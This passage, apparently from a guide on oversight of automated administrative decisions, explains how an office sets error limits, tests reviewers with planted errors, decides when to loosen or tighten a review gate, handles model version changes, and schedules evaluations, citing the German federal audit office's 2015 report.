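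| The software, the form or the law changes | Double the random sample for three months and repeat the planted-error test |

The limit of 12 errors balances the risk of false alarms against the risk of missing a real rise in the error rate. If the true rate stays at 1.5%, the office will reach 12 by chance in about 6% of quarters and tighten the gate unnecessarily. If the rate doubles to 3%, the office has a 78% chance of noticing within one quarter. An office whose errors do more harm should choose a lower limit and accept more false alarms.

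Sending more cases to review without adding staff can backfire. Another 400 cases a month would cut the average review from 15 minutes to 12.5, and reviewers would miss more errors in the cases they already had. So if reviewers miss too many planted errors, they need fewer cases or more time, even when the random sample also looks bad.

Loosening the gate should require stronger evidence than tightening it, because a mistake leaves people without a check they used to have. Suppose a rule sends 400 cases a month to review, and in a year reviewers correct 12 errors among 4,800 cases. Even if they catch only 55% of errors, the low end of the interval, the group contains about 22 errors, or 0.5%, well below the 1.5% among unreviewed cases. The office could stop reviewing these cases if the law allows it and if errors there do no more harm than elsewhere. A rule that protects a household's only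 income should stay even if errors are rare, since the office introduced it because of the harm an error would do.

An office with a blanket gate can prepare to review only the risky cases, without taking any risk, by having a trigger score every case in the background while reviewers continue to see them all. It has to examine a random sample of the low-scoring cases in full, just as it would after the change. Counting the errors that reviewers correct in those cases isn't enough, because reviewers with 3 minutes per case miss most errors.

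Moving the gate earlier makes sense when reviewers get the case too late. If a clerk has entered a claimant's income in the wrong field, as happened with many German tax returns, the proposal will be correct for the wrong figure, and the trigger may rate the case as safe. Checking the data entry could stop several such errors in the time one full review takes.

Old results lose their value when the system changes. Caputo wants an agency to give notice and update its documentation when a new version of a model materially changes outcomes, the reasons behind them or the groups affected. The agency would decide in advance how large a change in outcomes counts as material. The example office could run each new version on 1,000 past cases and treat the change as material if the share of refusals moved by more than one percentage point.

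Someone must also be required to review the results on fixed dates. Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, asked for this in its *Bericht an den Finanzausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2015), before the tax reform passed. The draft law called for "regular" evaluation of the risk system, and the auditors wanted exact intervals, criteria for success and a clear division of responsibility between federal and state authorities. The law still requires only that the evaluation be regular. The example office could review its results in the first week of each quarter and have someone outside the unit that runs the gate decide whether to change it. That person would have to give a written reason for leaving the gate as it is when a result crosses a limit.
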